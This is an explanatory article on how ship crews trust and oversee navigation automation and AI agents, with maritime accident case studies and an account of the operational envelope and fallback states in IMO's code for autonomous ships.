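The people who watch an agent work include the crews of other ships, who have no control over it. In *Decision-Making While Interacting With Unmanned Vessels*, Conceição, Sousa and colleagues (2023) tested whether navigators treat unmanned ships differently. They showed 110 people, mostly cadets and officers of the Portuguese Navy, six encounters on a static chart and radar picture: four crossings, one overtaking and one head-on meeting. The other vessel was randomly assigned to be manned, unmanned or of unknown status. Just before each encounter, the researchers reminded participants of the relevant rule, which was the same for all three types of vessel.

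Participants tended to change how near they planned to pass and how far they altered course when the other vessel was, or might be, unmanned. Most of these differences weren't statistically significant, and Conceição and colleagues say they needed more participants for each case. Another 33 people then had similar encounters in a simulator, where they could steer and see the result. On average, they left more room for unmanned and unidentified vessels than for manned ones.

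Participants were more favourable in the questionnaire, where their average confidence in autonomous ships was 3.2 out of 5. They gave the highest scores to the developers' intentions (3.8) and the lowest to familiarity (2.6). But the researchers found no evidence that confident participants behaved differently from doubtful ones. They ask why people who trust automation would act differently in the same situation. One answer is that a navigator who thinks the unmanned ship is probably fine may still give it a wider berth, to have extra time because its behaviour is unfamiliar.

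Whatever the reason, the extra room complicates the agent's task. If other vessels keep further away or turn sooner than usual, an agent designed for ordinary traffic will face slightly different conditions.

### Measuring whether trust fits

None of these scores shows whether trust is calibrated. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how well people tell a real signal from noise. It also offers a way to measure the calibration of trust through people's decisions instead of their attitudes. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes how the theory is applied to trust in automation and credits this use to a 2011 dissertation by Walliser.

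Suppose an agent proposes an action and the officer either accepts or rejects it. If the action is sound, accepting it is a hit and rejecting it is a miss. If the action is unsound, rejecting it is a correct rejection and accepting it is a false alarm. (The term "false alarm" is confusing here, because it means that the officer failed to object.) Well-calibrated officers have many hits and correct rejections. Misses are a sign of under-trust, and false alarms are a sign of over-trust.

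The invented figures below are for an officer who judged 100 of an agent's proposed actions in her first month with it and another 100 in her sixth. In each month, 80 of the actions were sound and 20 were unsound.

| | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| Trust score (1–7) | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Sound actions rightly accepted | 72 | 79 |
| Sound actions wrongly rejected | 8 | 1 |
| Unsound actions rightly rejected | 16 | 5 |
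| Unsound actions wrongly accepted | 4 | 15 |
| Correct decisions in total | 88 | 84 |

Her trust score has risen, and she now rejects hardly any good advice, but she also accepts 15 unsound actions instead of 4. The total doesn't show most of this change, because it falls only from 88 to 84.

A standard measure called d′ ("d-prime") shows how well she tells sound actions from unsound ones, whatever her general readiness to accept:

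d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. In the first month her hit rate is 72 out of 80 and her false-alarm rate is 4 out of 20, so her d′ is 2.12. By the sixth month it has fallen to 1.57. An officer who guessed at random would score 0. She has become more willing to accept the agent's actions and worse at telling which ones she should accept.

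When the agent is usually right, unsound actions that an officer accepts and sound actions that she rejects need separate counts. If only 2 actions in 100 were unsound, an officer who accepted everything without looking would make 98 correct decisions, but she would be useless as a supervisor because she would miss both unsound actions.

The method is hard to use at sea. Someone has to decide which actions were sound, and experts may disagree about whether a turn was early enough or a speed was safe, because COLREG gives no figures. Unsound actions should also be rare on a working ship, so it could take years to collect enough of them to judge one officer. A simulator can supply more, but participants who see an agent fail every few minutes will probably watch it more closely than they would on a quiet night at sea.

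Using very few failures avoids that problem, but a handful of responses can't show how well any one officer is calibrated.

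## What happens when crews trust ship automation too much or misread what it is doing?

Crews who trust automation too much may stop checking it and sail for a day or more on a false position, and crews who misread it can treat a working ship as broken. Both have happened on ships with much simpler automation than an AI agent. Officers on the cruise ship Royal Majesty were wrong about the position the autopilot was using. Officers on the New Zealand navy ship HMNZS Manawanui were wrong about whether the autopilot was on, and those on the destroyer USS John S. McCain were wrong about which console controlled the steering.

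### A failed input: the Royal Majesty

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot followed a programmed track, and used positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. About an hour into the voyage the receiver lost its satellite signal because the antenna cable had come apart, according to NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). (NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

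The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its speed and its compass heading. The autopilot accepted these estimates as if they were satellite positions and stopped correcting for drift. An east-northeasterly wind and sea pushed the ship 17 nautical miles off its track in about 33 hours, an average of half a knot, which is too slow for anyone to feel.

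The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and displaying the small letters "DR" and "SOL" from then on. But it was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer hadn't connected it to a louder external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers hadn't programmed it to read that mark because they expected a receiver without satellite signals to send blank or frozen positions.

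As a safeguard, the autopilot continuously calculated its own dead-reckoning position and would sound a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed log, so the two positions agreed even though both were wrong.

Past experience made the silence more reassuring. When the crew had seen GPS trouble before, the map on the radar display had jumped about and the loud alarm had usually sounded, so they had some reason to expect that a GPS failure would be obvious. The officers were relying on the backup alarm instead of the primary indication, the letters on the receiver. The NTSB called this a "primary/backup inversion", a term from the researchers Wiener and Curry.

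On the second evening, they missed one cue after another:

- **About 18:45:** the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. Glare stopped him from confirming it by eye, and he didn't mention this when the master asked about the buoy.
- **After 20:30:** lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket Island. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing.
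- **By 21:45:** the second officer had not seen the next buoy, but he told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".
- **After 22:10:** a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the second officer again took no action.

The ship ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket at 22:25. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The depth alarm was still set to zero, the setting for harbours. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes earlier.

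The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plot was bound to match the map. A separate receiver for Loran-C, a radio navigation system with transmitters on land, showed the correct position at the grounding site. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found that their positions differed by about a mile. The NTSB still concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the receivers, since regular comparison should have revealed the growing error.

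The NTSB listed the officers' over-reliance first in its statement of probable cause, which also included poor training, deficiencies in the bridge system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. The agency suggested that three and a half years of reliable GPS may have convinced the officers that they didn't need a second source. On Lee and See's graph, their trust would have become over-trust because the system's capability dropped while their trust stayed the same. The autopilot's manual already contained a warning that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

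### An unnoticed mode: HMNZS Manawanui

Mode confusion occurs when someone mistakes which mode an automated system is in and so expects the wrong response from the controls. On 5 October 2024 the Manawanui was surveying the seabed off Upolu, Samoa. Its two main azimuth thrusters were swivelling propellers that both drove and steered the ship. The officer in charge could steer by hand or use the autopilot. The ship switched between the two four times in the nine minutes up to 18:13, according to the reconstruction in *Court of Inquiry*, the New Zealand Defence Force's final report on the ship's loss.

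The last change left the ship on autopilot with a heading of 340 degrees, towards a reef. The officer then tried to turn away, apparently believing he was steering by hand.

| Time | On the bridge | The ship's response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:14:47 | The officer tries to turn to starboard | It stays on 340 degrees |
| 18:15:20 | An electronic chart alarm sounds, and nobody comments on it | It stays on 340 degrees |
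| 18:15:53 | The officer asks for a sharper turn and about 75 per cent power | It still does not turn |
| 18:16:43 | He orders the thrusters astern (backwards) at 80 per cent power | The thrusters do not move to the ordered angle |
| 18:17:00 | He increases power to 100 per cent | Both thrusters keep pushing ahead |
| 18:17:53 | He reports 10 knots and increasing | It keeps accelerating |
| 18:17:59 | The captain tells him to turn instead of going astern | It hits the reef at about 10.7 knots |
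| 18:27:40 | The crew disengages the autopilot | The thrusters respond again |

Acting on his mistaken belief, the officer applied power to drive the ship backwards, but this drove it ahead, speeding it up from about 6 knots to nearly 11. It travelled another 365 metres across the reef before it stuck. Nobody asked about taking it "out of auto" until about ten minutes after the first impact, and by then the crew couldn't get it off the reef. Everyone abandoned ship safely, and it later caught fire, capsized and sank.

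The Court found no evidence of a power, steering or control failure. It attributed the grounding to errors by the crew, who had put the ship on a heading towards land and had not disengaged the autopilot. In NZDF's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), the Chief of Navy said the crew had not realised that the autopilot was still on.

The crew could also have regained control without working out what was wrong. The first step in the drill for a thruster failure is to take the ship out of autopilot, which would have given the officer control even though the thrusters had not failed.

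Gaps in training help explain why nobody took it. The officer in charge held the navy's endorsement for this ship, but the Court decided that he wasn't eligible for it because he hadn't completed the required courses. Neither the captain nor the officer's supervisor on the bridge had the endorsement. The crew had planned to practise engineering breakdowns that morning but did not, because the ship was close to the reef. Just over a minute before the ship failed to turn, the officer and his supervisor were discussing breakdown drills.

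The people on the bridge didn't know the autopilot was on, so they weren't relying on it to keep them off the reef, and over-trust is a poor description of this accident. Better-calibrated trust in the autopilot would have helped only if they had known they were using it. They thought the thrusters were faulty, so if anything they trusted those too little.

### Steering at another console: USS John S. McCain

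Early on 21 August 2017, the John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the busy Singapore Strait. The helmsman was controlling both the steering and the propellers. The commanding officer ordered a second sailor to take over the propellers at another station, the lee helm. During the change, somebody accidentally transferred the steering to the lee helm as well.

The helmsman found that he couldn't steer and thought the steering had failed. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) found that steering was available the whole time from the lee helm. The system was in a backup manual mode that lacked a safeguard against accidental transfers, so steering could shift to the lee helm without any action by the helmsman.

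The ship began turning to port, towards the tanker. According to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the sailors had also unlinked the throttles of the port and starboard propellers while trying to transfer control. When ordered to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the port propeller, which made the ship turn faster. Nobody was checking how he carried out the order. A mistaken rudder movement from a third steering position, in the stern, then delayed the turn away.

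The ships collided at 05:24. Ten of the destroyer's sailors died, 48 were injured, and the damage to the destroyer exceeded $100 million, according to NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. The destroyer had an emergency button that would have returned control to the helmsman's console. NTSB concluded that pressing it when the steering seemed to fail would probably have prevented the collision, according to the findings reproduced by PassageMaker.

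Other findings explain why the sailors were confused. The written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations, and training had not ensured that the crew could do it. The design of the touch-screen controls made the errors more likely. Several sailors on watch, particularly the lee helmsman, were acutely fatigued. The NTSB named the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to the poor training and procedures, as the probable cause.

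Professional Mariner reported that the navy decided to replace the touch screens on its destroyers with mechanical controls. But the NTSB recommended that crews use the computer-assisted steering modes except in an emergency. The crew had removed a protection by choosing a more manual mode, so the lesson isn't simply that ships should have less automation.

To a helmsman, steering that has moved to another console can look much like steering that has broken. In a 2023 accident, the steering did malfunction. When the crew transferred control from one side of the bridge to the centre, the rudder swung hard to port against the helmsman's actions, according to Marine Link. The chief officer pressed the transfer button again several times. The master regained control with the emergency override after about a minute, too late to avoid hitting a moored bulk carrier. An override was the right response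 in both accidents, although only this ship had a fault.

### Collisions with uncrewed vessels

There are few official findings about accidents with uncrewed vessels. The US Coast Guard investigated one accident in which a 16-foot autonomous vessel hit a rowing boat in Baltimore on 7 August 2024. A test required the vessel's anti-collision system to be off, and a reduced crew was watching from another vessel, according to Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*. The rower jumped into the river moments before the collision, which destroyed the rowing boat.

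This accident provides little evidence about how well the anti-collision system works, because it wasn't running. It does show that people outside a vessel may also not know which mode it is in. The testers had reason to know that the vessel would not avoid other boats, but a rower could hardly tell that by looking at it.

The crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend and the uncrewed vessel X-18 collided in a North Sea wind farm on 19 September 2025. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch opened an investigation, Riviera reported. *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, published by CHIRP, a British programme that collects confidential safety reports, describes what may be the same accident. The crewed vessel was heading into the sun's reflection, and its crew reportedly did not see the uncrewed vessel, which lay low in the water and sank immediately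 after the collision. People who have trouble seeing an uncrewed vessel may not keep clear of it, even where COLREG requires them to.

Another report, CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number of yachts*, describes an uncrewed vessel and its support boat leaving a fuelling jetty as many yachts entered the harbour. Neither could manoeuvre safely in the crowd. Trusting the automation more or less would have made little difference by then, although someone might have chosen a quieter time to leave.

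These cases mainly concern testing, visibility and lack of room, so they are weak evidence about over-trust in AI agents. The best evidence about people misreading automation still comes from ships with full crews.

### From autopilots to AI agents

The Royal Majesty, the Manawanui and the John S. McCain would fall outside IMO's Code for autonomous ships, which excludes passenger ships and warships. But the ships it covers will face similar problems.

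The problem of failed inputs carries over most directly to AI agents, which also need the ship's position, its heading and data on nearby traffic. An agent can be confidently wrong if any of these is false. It could compare GPS with radar, depth and the chart, which the Royal Majesty's autopilot did not do. But the comparison helps only if the sources are independent, and a complicated agent may make it harder for an officer to see which ones share a sensor.

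Mode confusion could become more common, because an agent can do more things in more ways. If people can do each of the Code's four navigation tasks by hand, with an agent's advice, by supervising an agent, or by leaving the agent to act alone, there are 256 possible combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 4). A real ship would use only a few of them, but the Manawanui's officer lost track of which of two modes the ship was in.

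Confusion over who has control is also harder to resolve when some of the people involved are ashore. The sailors on the John S. McCain shared a bridge and could have looked at each other's screens, but a master aboard and a remote operator would have to rely on their displays and a communication link.

The accidents are less informative about an agent's judgement. The Royal Majesty's autopilot followed its set track, and the Manawanui's held its set heading. An officer who knew the input, the mode and the station in control could have predicted what each ship would do. An officer who knew the same things about an AI agent could still be surprised, for instance if the agent mistook a fishing boat for a wave. The Royal Majesty's receiver displayed "DR" when it lost its signal, but an agent that misclassifies a boat may give no warning, because none of its equipment has failed.

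An agent could also prevent some accidents of this kind. When the Manawanui's autopilot held its course towards a reef, a working grounding-avoidance agent should have turned the ship or raised the alarm. On the Royal Majesty, such an agent would have helped only if it had used something besides the GPS position, which wrongly showed the ship in deep water.

### Why accidents can't show how often reliance was justified

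To know whether relying on automation without checking it raises the risk of grounding, and by how much, someone would have to study safe passages as well as accidents. Investigators look for the causes of one accident and don't measure how often the same behaviour ends safely. If officers had relied on automation without checking it in 9 out of 10 groundings, but also in 9 out of 10 safe passages, groundings would be no more common with unchecked reliance than without it.

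Over three years, the officers of the Royal Majesty stood many watches in which they followed the map and the map was right. Even a count of those watches wouldn't show how often their reliance was justified. Reliance is justified when the officer has good grounds to think that the system can handle the situation, and a safe arrival doesn't prove that the officer had them. An officer who ignores a missing buoy is careless whether or not the GPS is working.

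Knowing the outcome also makes the cues look clearer. The chief officer's radar target appeared at about the time, bearing and distance he expected. With a working GPS, he would almost certainly have been right about the buoy, and nobody would have asked whether he had seen it with his own eyes. The second officer has less excuse, because he had several warnings and gave the master a false report.

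Under-trust is harder to find in accident reports than over-trust. If an officer switches off a useful warning and the ship then hits something, investigators may record a poor lookout instead of a failure to use the automation. MAIB noted both problems in its 2025 annual report, observing that "humans do not make good monitors" and are often reluctant to use alerts that would warn them of trouble, according to Nautilus Federation's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* (2025).

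Records from uneventful voyages could supply the missing comparison, but ordinary logs would not contain enough detail. Although the Manawanui's voyage recorder captured voices, alarms and thruster movements, the NZDF Court had to infer from the thruster movements when the autopilot was on. To judge whether an officer's reliance on the automation was justified, researchers would also need to know what the officer checked and what they believed the automation was doing.

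## How is the limit of an agent's competence written down?

Under IMO's Code, the company seeking approval for a ship writes the limit down as an operational design domain for each automated function and as an operational envelope for the whole ship. It also states what the ship will do if it can't stay inside the envelope. A conventional ship has no comparable document. Waters (2026) notes in *The Voluntary MASS Code* that conventional ships typically face no limits on where and in what conditions they operate, apart from draught and ice. The master decides whether the fog is too thick or the strait too crowded. Before an agent can take over that work, somebody has to write part of the master's judgement down as limits.

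### From one function to the whole ship

The company starts with a concept of operations. This document describes the ship's equipment, its routes, the people involved and the rules for switching between modes of operation. The flag state bases each step of the approval on it, and the company should re-evaluate it whenever the hardware, software, operation or management changes. The rest of the scheme fits inside it:

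| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Operational design domain | The conditions in which one system or function works as intended |
| Operational envelope | The capabilities and limits of the whole ship |
| Degraded state | A function has left its domain, but the ship is still within its envelope |
| Fallback state | A predefined state that the ship enters when it can't stay within its envelope |
| Contingency plan | Predefined actions for when the ship can't stay in a fallback state either |
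| Unsafe state | The ship is outside its envelope and not in a fallback state |

A function can leave its domain without taking the ship out of its envelope because the ship often has another way to do the same job. If one radar fails, a second can replace it. The ship can also make the job easier, for instance by slowing down. The envelope should cover "all reasonably foreseeable degraded states", so the company has to work out in advance which losses the ship can withstand. The ship can also leave its envelope while every function is within its domain, for instance if two functions together need more electricity than the ship can generate.

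The Code's terms are not fully consistent. It defines a degraded state as a deviation in normal operation, but defines normal operation as anything within the envelope, which includes degraded states. Its chapter on system design uses "fallback state" for a system that keeps running at reduced performance, which elsewhere would be a degraded state. Lloyd's Register, a classification society that studied the subject with the University of Warwick, also found ambiguities and proposed a refined version of the envelope. The wording matters because an operator who reads "fallback" on a screen needs to know whether the voyage is continuing or has been abandoned.

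### What the envelope contains

According to the Code, an envelope should contain:

- the ship's functions and states, and what the ship will be used for
- the area of operation, including communications coverage and traffic
- environmental limits, such as wind, sea state, visibility, depth, current and time of day
- limits that apply to different modes of operation during a single voyage
- the division of functions and tasks between people and software
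- anything else with a significant effect on the ship's operation.

The division of tasks belongs in the written limit because a ship's competence depends on who is helping. An agent that can handle a busy strait with a remote operator watching may not be able to handle it alone. The design documents for each function give similar information for that function, along with its foreseeable malfunctions and what must be in place before anyone switches it on.

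IMO supplies the headings but no numbers. Its template for the concept of operations suggests a traffic limit of "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles" and leaves the company to set X. The numbers should come from a risk assessment. The Code refers to several methods for this, including RBAT, a tool that DNV developed for the European Maritime Safety Agency.

Suppose the hazard is that a ship runs down a small wooden boat in fog. In calm water its radar detects such a boat at one nautical mile, and the ship needs six minutes to confirm the echo, choose a turn and get clear. At 13 knots it would reach a stationary boat in 4.6 minutes, which is too soon. At 7 knots it would take 8.6 minutes, so the company could set a limit of 7 knots in fog. But if two-metre waves cut the radar's detection distance to 0.6 nautical miles, the ship has only 5.1 minutes at 7 knots, so it also needs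 a lower wave limit in fog than in clear weather.

The assessment should cover both single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, such as a fire that destroys two supposedly separate cables. The company should remove hazards by design where it can and protect against the rest with independent layers, using more layers for greater risks. The standard for sufficient protection is vague. A fallback state should not create an "intolerable risk", which the Code defines as a risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable, so in practice the company and the flag state have to agree on what they will tolerate.

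A research project called B ZERO shows what a list with numbers looks like. It aimed to let a ship's bridge go unattended for eight hours while the crew stayed aboard. In 2021 Ugé and Hochgeschurz, in *Learning to Swim*, published a preliminary design domain with 15 factors, including these:

| Condition | Limit | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | Beaufort 8 or more | Takes over the watch |
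| Visibility | 3 nautical miles or less | Evaluates the situation |
| Roll | 10 degrees or more | Evaluates the situation |
| Close encounter in which the ship must give way | Closest approach within 1.5 miles and 12 minutes | Evaluates the situation |
| Traffic | "Heavy", still to be defined | Takes over the watch |
| Failure of radar, AIS, GPS, steering or another listed system | Any one of them | Takes over the watch |

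An officer who evaluates the situation can choose one of the agent's suggested manoeuvres and leave the agent in control, but not when the limit calls for a takeover. The last row is strict because a single listed failure ends autonomous operation even if the ship has a backup. This rule is easier to accept on a ship with a crew on board than on one without.

The factors came from a literature search, a questionnaire that six project partners answered, and two workshops. They reflect experienced people's judgement more than measured risk. The project wanted the master to be able to adjust many of the limits, because a roll that is dangerous for one ship may be harmless for another. That is sensible, but the written boundary would mean little if a master could raise any limit at will. Under the Code, such adjustments would have to stay within a range that the flag state had approved.

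### Fog, a lost link and a broken thruster

The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) describes the Genbu, a container ship that can navigate by itself within defined boundaries, such as specific routes or mapped coastal corridors. The classification society ClassNK certified it on 26 January 2026. The foundation, which finances Japan's MEGURI 2040 project, reports that the 134.9-metre ship began regular service between Kobe, Osaka, Nagoya, Yokohama and Tokyo four days later.

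The Alder is an invented and slightly smaller ship, with invented limits. It carries containers along a coast with nobody aboard, and its master works in a remote operations centre. Its envelope has one set of limits for normal conditions and a tighter set for when its cameras are outside their design domain:

| | Cameras working | Cameras degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | Up to 30 knots | Up to 20 knots |
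| Wave height | Up to 2.5 metres | Up to 1.5 metres |
| Visibility | At least 2 nautical miles | At least 0.5 nautical miles |
| Other ships within six nautical miles | Up to 8 | Up to 4 |
| Longest break in the link to shore | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Speed | Up to 13 knots | Up to 7 knots |

At 02:10 fog reduces visibility to 1.5 miles. The cameras can't reliably detect boats when visibility is below 2 miles, so they are now outside their domain. The Alder still has two radars and AIS. The wind is 12 knots, the waves are 0.8 metres high, and there are three other ships within six miles. The agent slows the ship to 7 knots and alerts the master. The Alder is in a degraded state but remains within its envelope, and the voyage continues.

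At 03:05 the link to shore fails, and so does its backup. Once the outage passes the 30-second limit, the ship enters its fallback state because nobody can supervise it or intervene. It sails at 5 knots to a waiting area 2.5 miles away, which takes half an hour, and then holds its position to within 150 metres. It must still avoid other ships under COLREG. It will resume the voyage only when the link has worked for ten minutes and the master agrees.

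The Code says a ship should be able to notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state. The Alder can't, because its link to them has failed. The centre therefore needs its own alarm for lost contact, and its staff need to know in advance where the ship will go.

At 03:50 the bow thruster, a sideways propeller that helps hold the ship in place, breaks down. The wind pushes the Alder out of its 150-metre circle. The ship can no longer stay in its fallback state, so it starts its contingency plan. It drops anchor, switches to the lights and fog signals of an anchored ship, and broadcasts a radio warning. The centre, which has had no contact for 45 minutes, sends a tug.

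Until the anchor holds, the Alder is in an unsafe state. Whether it was also unsafe on the way to the waiting area depends on how the company's document defines the fallback state. If that state covers only holding position, the ship spent half an hour outside its envelope without being in a fallback state. The company should define the state as beginning when the ship turns towards the waiting area, and should assess the risks of both the passage and the wait.

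The Code recommends more than one independent fallback state where the risk assessment shows a need. The company could also have listed anchoring as a fallback state. When the thruster broke, the Alder would then have moved from one fallback state to another without triggering the contingency plan.

The thruster's importance also depends on the circumstances, which a list of failures ranked by seriousness would not show. In clear weather on the open sea, with the link working, its failure would have put the ship in a degraded state at most, because a ship doesn't steer with a bow thruster at 13 knots.

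### Limits for an agent that runs generators

The Alder also has an agent that starts and stops its three generators, each of which can supply 500 kilowatts. The limits of this agent's domain might be:

- The agent keeps each running generator at or below 85 per cent of its capacity.
- It never starts a generator that someone has locked for maintenance.
- After a total power failure it tries one restart, then leaves the decision to a person.
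- It carries on working if the link to shore fails.

These limits are easier to write than those for navigation because the ship can measure nearly every quantity in them. But the agent's domain also depends on the rest of the ship. On passage the Alder needs 400 kilowatts, which one generator can supply. To hold its position with the bow thruster it needs 700, which takes two. If two generators broke down, the ship could continue its voyage on the third without any sign of trouble, but it could not hold its position, which is its fallback state. The envelope should therefore require two working generators at all times. This is consistent with the Code, under which machinery should be able to support the predefined fallback states.

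### Who does what, and when

The idea of an operational envelope that includes people comes largely from researchers in Norway. The car industry already had the operational design domain, which describes the conditions for automated driving but not what the human must do. *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (Fjørtoft and Rødseth, 2020) extended it into a tool for describing how operators and automation work together.

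*Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) explains why ships need an operational envelope more than cars do. A large ship costs so much, and can do so much damage, that paying people to supervise it makes economic sense. Most merchant ships are also slow and have room to manoeuvre, which gives an operator time to understand a problem. Software can model wind and rocks, but it generally can't predict what a person steering another ship will do.

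Their envelope has two parts. The state space, written O, contains every combination of outside conditions and technical condition in which the ship should work. "Visibility 1.5 miles, three ships nearby, cameras degraded" would be part of one such state. The function mapping assigns each function in each state to people, automation or both.

The state space is built from use cases, such as berthing or sailing in sheltered water:

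O = U₁ ∪ U₂ ∪ U₃ ∪ …

Here each U is the set of states that one use case covers, and ∪ means "combined with". For each function, every state in O must belong to exactly one mapping. If a state belonged to none, nobody would be responsible for the function in that state. If it belonged to two, a person and the software might each leave the function to the other.

Rødseth and colleagues also put time into the envelope. The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe without help. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest an operator might need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. They suggest about a minute for someone who is awake but busy and 20 minutes for a crew that is asleep. An operator can safely be away from the controls only if:

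T_DL > T_MR

The deadline for the whole ship is the shortest deadline of any function. If the agents can manage the power supply for two hours but navigation for only four minutes, an operator who needs five minutes to take over will be too late. Whether real operators can meet such deadlines is a separate question.

As an example, Rødseth and colleagues used a voyage between the Norwegian ports of Orkanger and Trondheim. The return trip has 20 legs and port operations, which they reduced to six use cases. They divided three functions (navigation, cargo handling and energy production) into eight mappings. For instance, they combined navigation in port and in dense traffic into a single function that an operator controls.

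An owner who wanted to use the ship on a new route would not have to repeat the whole approval if every use case on that route fell within an existing one. When they wrote, five of the six sets of guidelines they examined tied approval to a particular area. IMO's Code still includes the area in the envelope, but after a change the company needs to repeat only the affected part of the risk assessment.

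This shortcut can fail if the list of conditions leaves out something important. Two fjords could have the same depth, waves and traffic density but different local customs, such as the Norwegian ferry captains' habit of giving way to cruise ships.

### Where does a task end?

All of this assumes designers can tell where one function stops and another starts. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, argue that designers often can't do this on a warship. Every system is part of a larger one, so deciding what counts as a complete task is partly subjective, and the boundary may move later.

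The Alder's agent may need no help if its task is to follow a line between two points, but if its task is to bring the cargo safely to port, it needs people to decide what to do about a closed harbour or a sick lookout on a nearby yacht. A designer who defines the task as steering alone can call the agent fully autonomous and overlook the human work around it. Frizell and Weir warn that this can hide the need for an operator who is experienced, practised and aware of the situation.

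In one example, several operators on a team each control one subtask with some automated help. The designers then automate two of the subtasks and assign one person to monitor both. This creates a monitoring job, which people do badly when they have to do it for long periods, even though each automated subtask looks self-contained. Such a job is harder to spot in a large crew with many connected systems.

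Battle damage can also push a warship's systems beyond their limits without warning. A self-driving car approved only for motorways can plan to hand over control before it reaches the exit, but a damaged warship may have no time to prepare, and its situation is more complicated than anything on a motorway. Frizell and Weir therefore recommend avoiding, where possible, systems that act alone only in selected conditions. They advise designers either to keep a person in control or to automate a complete task and accept occasional failures.

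Their advice conflicts with IMO's scheme, which is built around agents that act alone in specified conditions. Much of the disagreement is about how much warning people get. An officer on a coastal ship can often see fog in the forecast hours ahead, but a fire or sudden flooding could give a merchant crew as little warning as an attack gives a naval crew.

### Where written limits fall short

COLREG's vaguer requirements, such as a safe speed and good seamanship, are a problem for any written boundary. The company can replace them with numbers, as the B ZERO project did with its 1.5 miles and 12 minutes. It can keep the agent out of places that demand the most judgement, as B ZERO's designers did by excluding shallow water and areas where shore stations manage traffic. Or it can have the agent call a person, but if that happens too often, there is little point in leaving the bridge unattended.

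Numerical limits work reasonably well as a trigger for calling someone, but they are a poor substitute for the rule itself. An agent can stay 1.5 miles from another ship and still confuse its crew with a series of small turns. *Act now, not later*, a commentary on the Code by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, points out that COLREG assumes a master who exercises seamanship. Since COLREG applies in full, a ship could stay within every numerical limit in its envelope and still break the law.

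Traffic limits have a similar weakness. They are set as a number of ships, but the difficulty depends on what the people steering those ships do. Eight ships in an orderly lane may be easier to handle than two whose officers have misunderstood each other.

Another weakness is that conditions that are acceptable individually can be dangerous together. The Alder's table has two columns because its designers considered fog combined with waves. But with its cameras working, the ship could still meet 29 knots of wind, 2.4-metre waves, visibility of 2.1 miles and eight other ships at once. Every figure is within its limit, though this may be the hardest situation the envelope allows. If the company tested each limit only in otherwise easy conditions, it would know almost nothing about this case. Six conditions with three levels each make 729 combinations, not counting equipment failures.

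The company could set every limit low enough for the worst combination of conditions, but the ship would then stay in port on many days when it could sail safely. It could instead let one limit depend on another, so that the permitted wind falls as visibility falls. That would be more accurate but harder for an officer to remember. Most of B ZERO's limits apply to one condition at a time. The exceptions include the close encounter, which combines distance and time, and the loss of a radar target, which counts only if AIS data are missing too. Under the Code, the ship should be safe in all operating conditions within its envelope. This implies that the company has to consider combinations, but the Code doesn't specify how many.

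Conditions that nobody has thought of are the hardest to write down. Suppose the Alder passes a half-built wind farm whose cranes produce false radar echoes. The weather is good, traffic is light and the link works, so the ship appears to be well inside its envelope. Under the Code, an automated system should be able to detect whether it is within its design domain, but it can't check a condition that isn't on the envelope's list. The catch-all heading for other significant factors helps only if someone recognises the factor beforehand.

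Rødseth and colleagues' mathematics can show that every state on the list has someone responsible for it, but not that the list is complete, which they acknowledge is still a research problem. Frizell and Weir add that complex systems often fail while doing exactly what their programmers intended, because a designer's assumption was wrong. STPA, one of the methods the Code refers to, was developed to find this kind of failure by looking for unsafe actions even where no component has broken. It should leave fewer surprises, but analysts still have to imagine the circumstances that would make an action unsafe.

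For these reasons, it's best to treat a written boundary as a claim about the agent, one that tests and experience can prove wrong. It's still much better than no boundary, because without the Alder's table nobody could say whether the ship should have slowed down at 02:10 or stopped at 03:05.

### Should IMO have been more specific?

IMO wrote a "goal-based" code, which states what a ship must achieve but not how. Two of its aims are to favour no technology over another and to avoid unintended barriers to new ones. DNV describes the Code as a step towards helping regulation keep up with rapid technical change.

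There is a good case for setting most numerical limits in each ship's own documents, since ships differ in size, stability and crew. A universal minimum visibility of three miles might suit a ship that depends on ordinary cameras, but it would needlessly stop one with better sensors and could be too low for one with a poor radar. A fixed figure would also be out of date by the time governments agreed on it, as the Code itself took nearly a decade.

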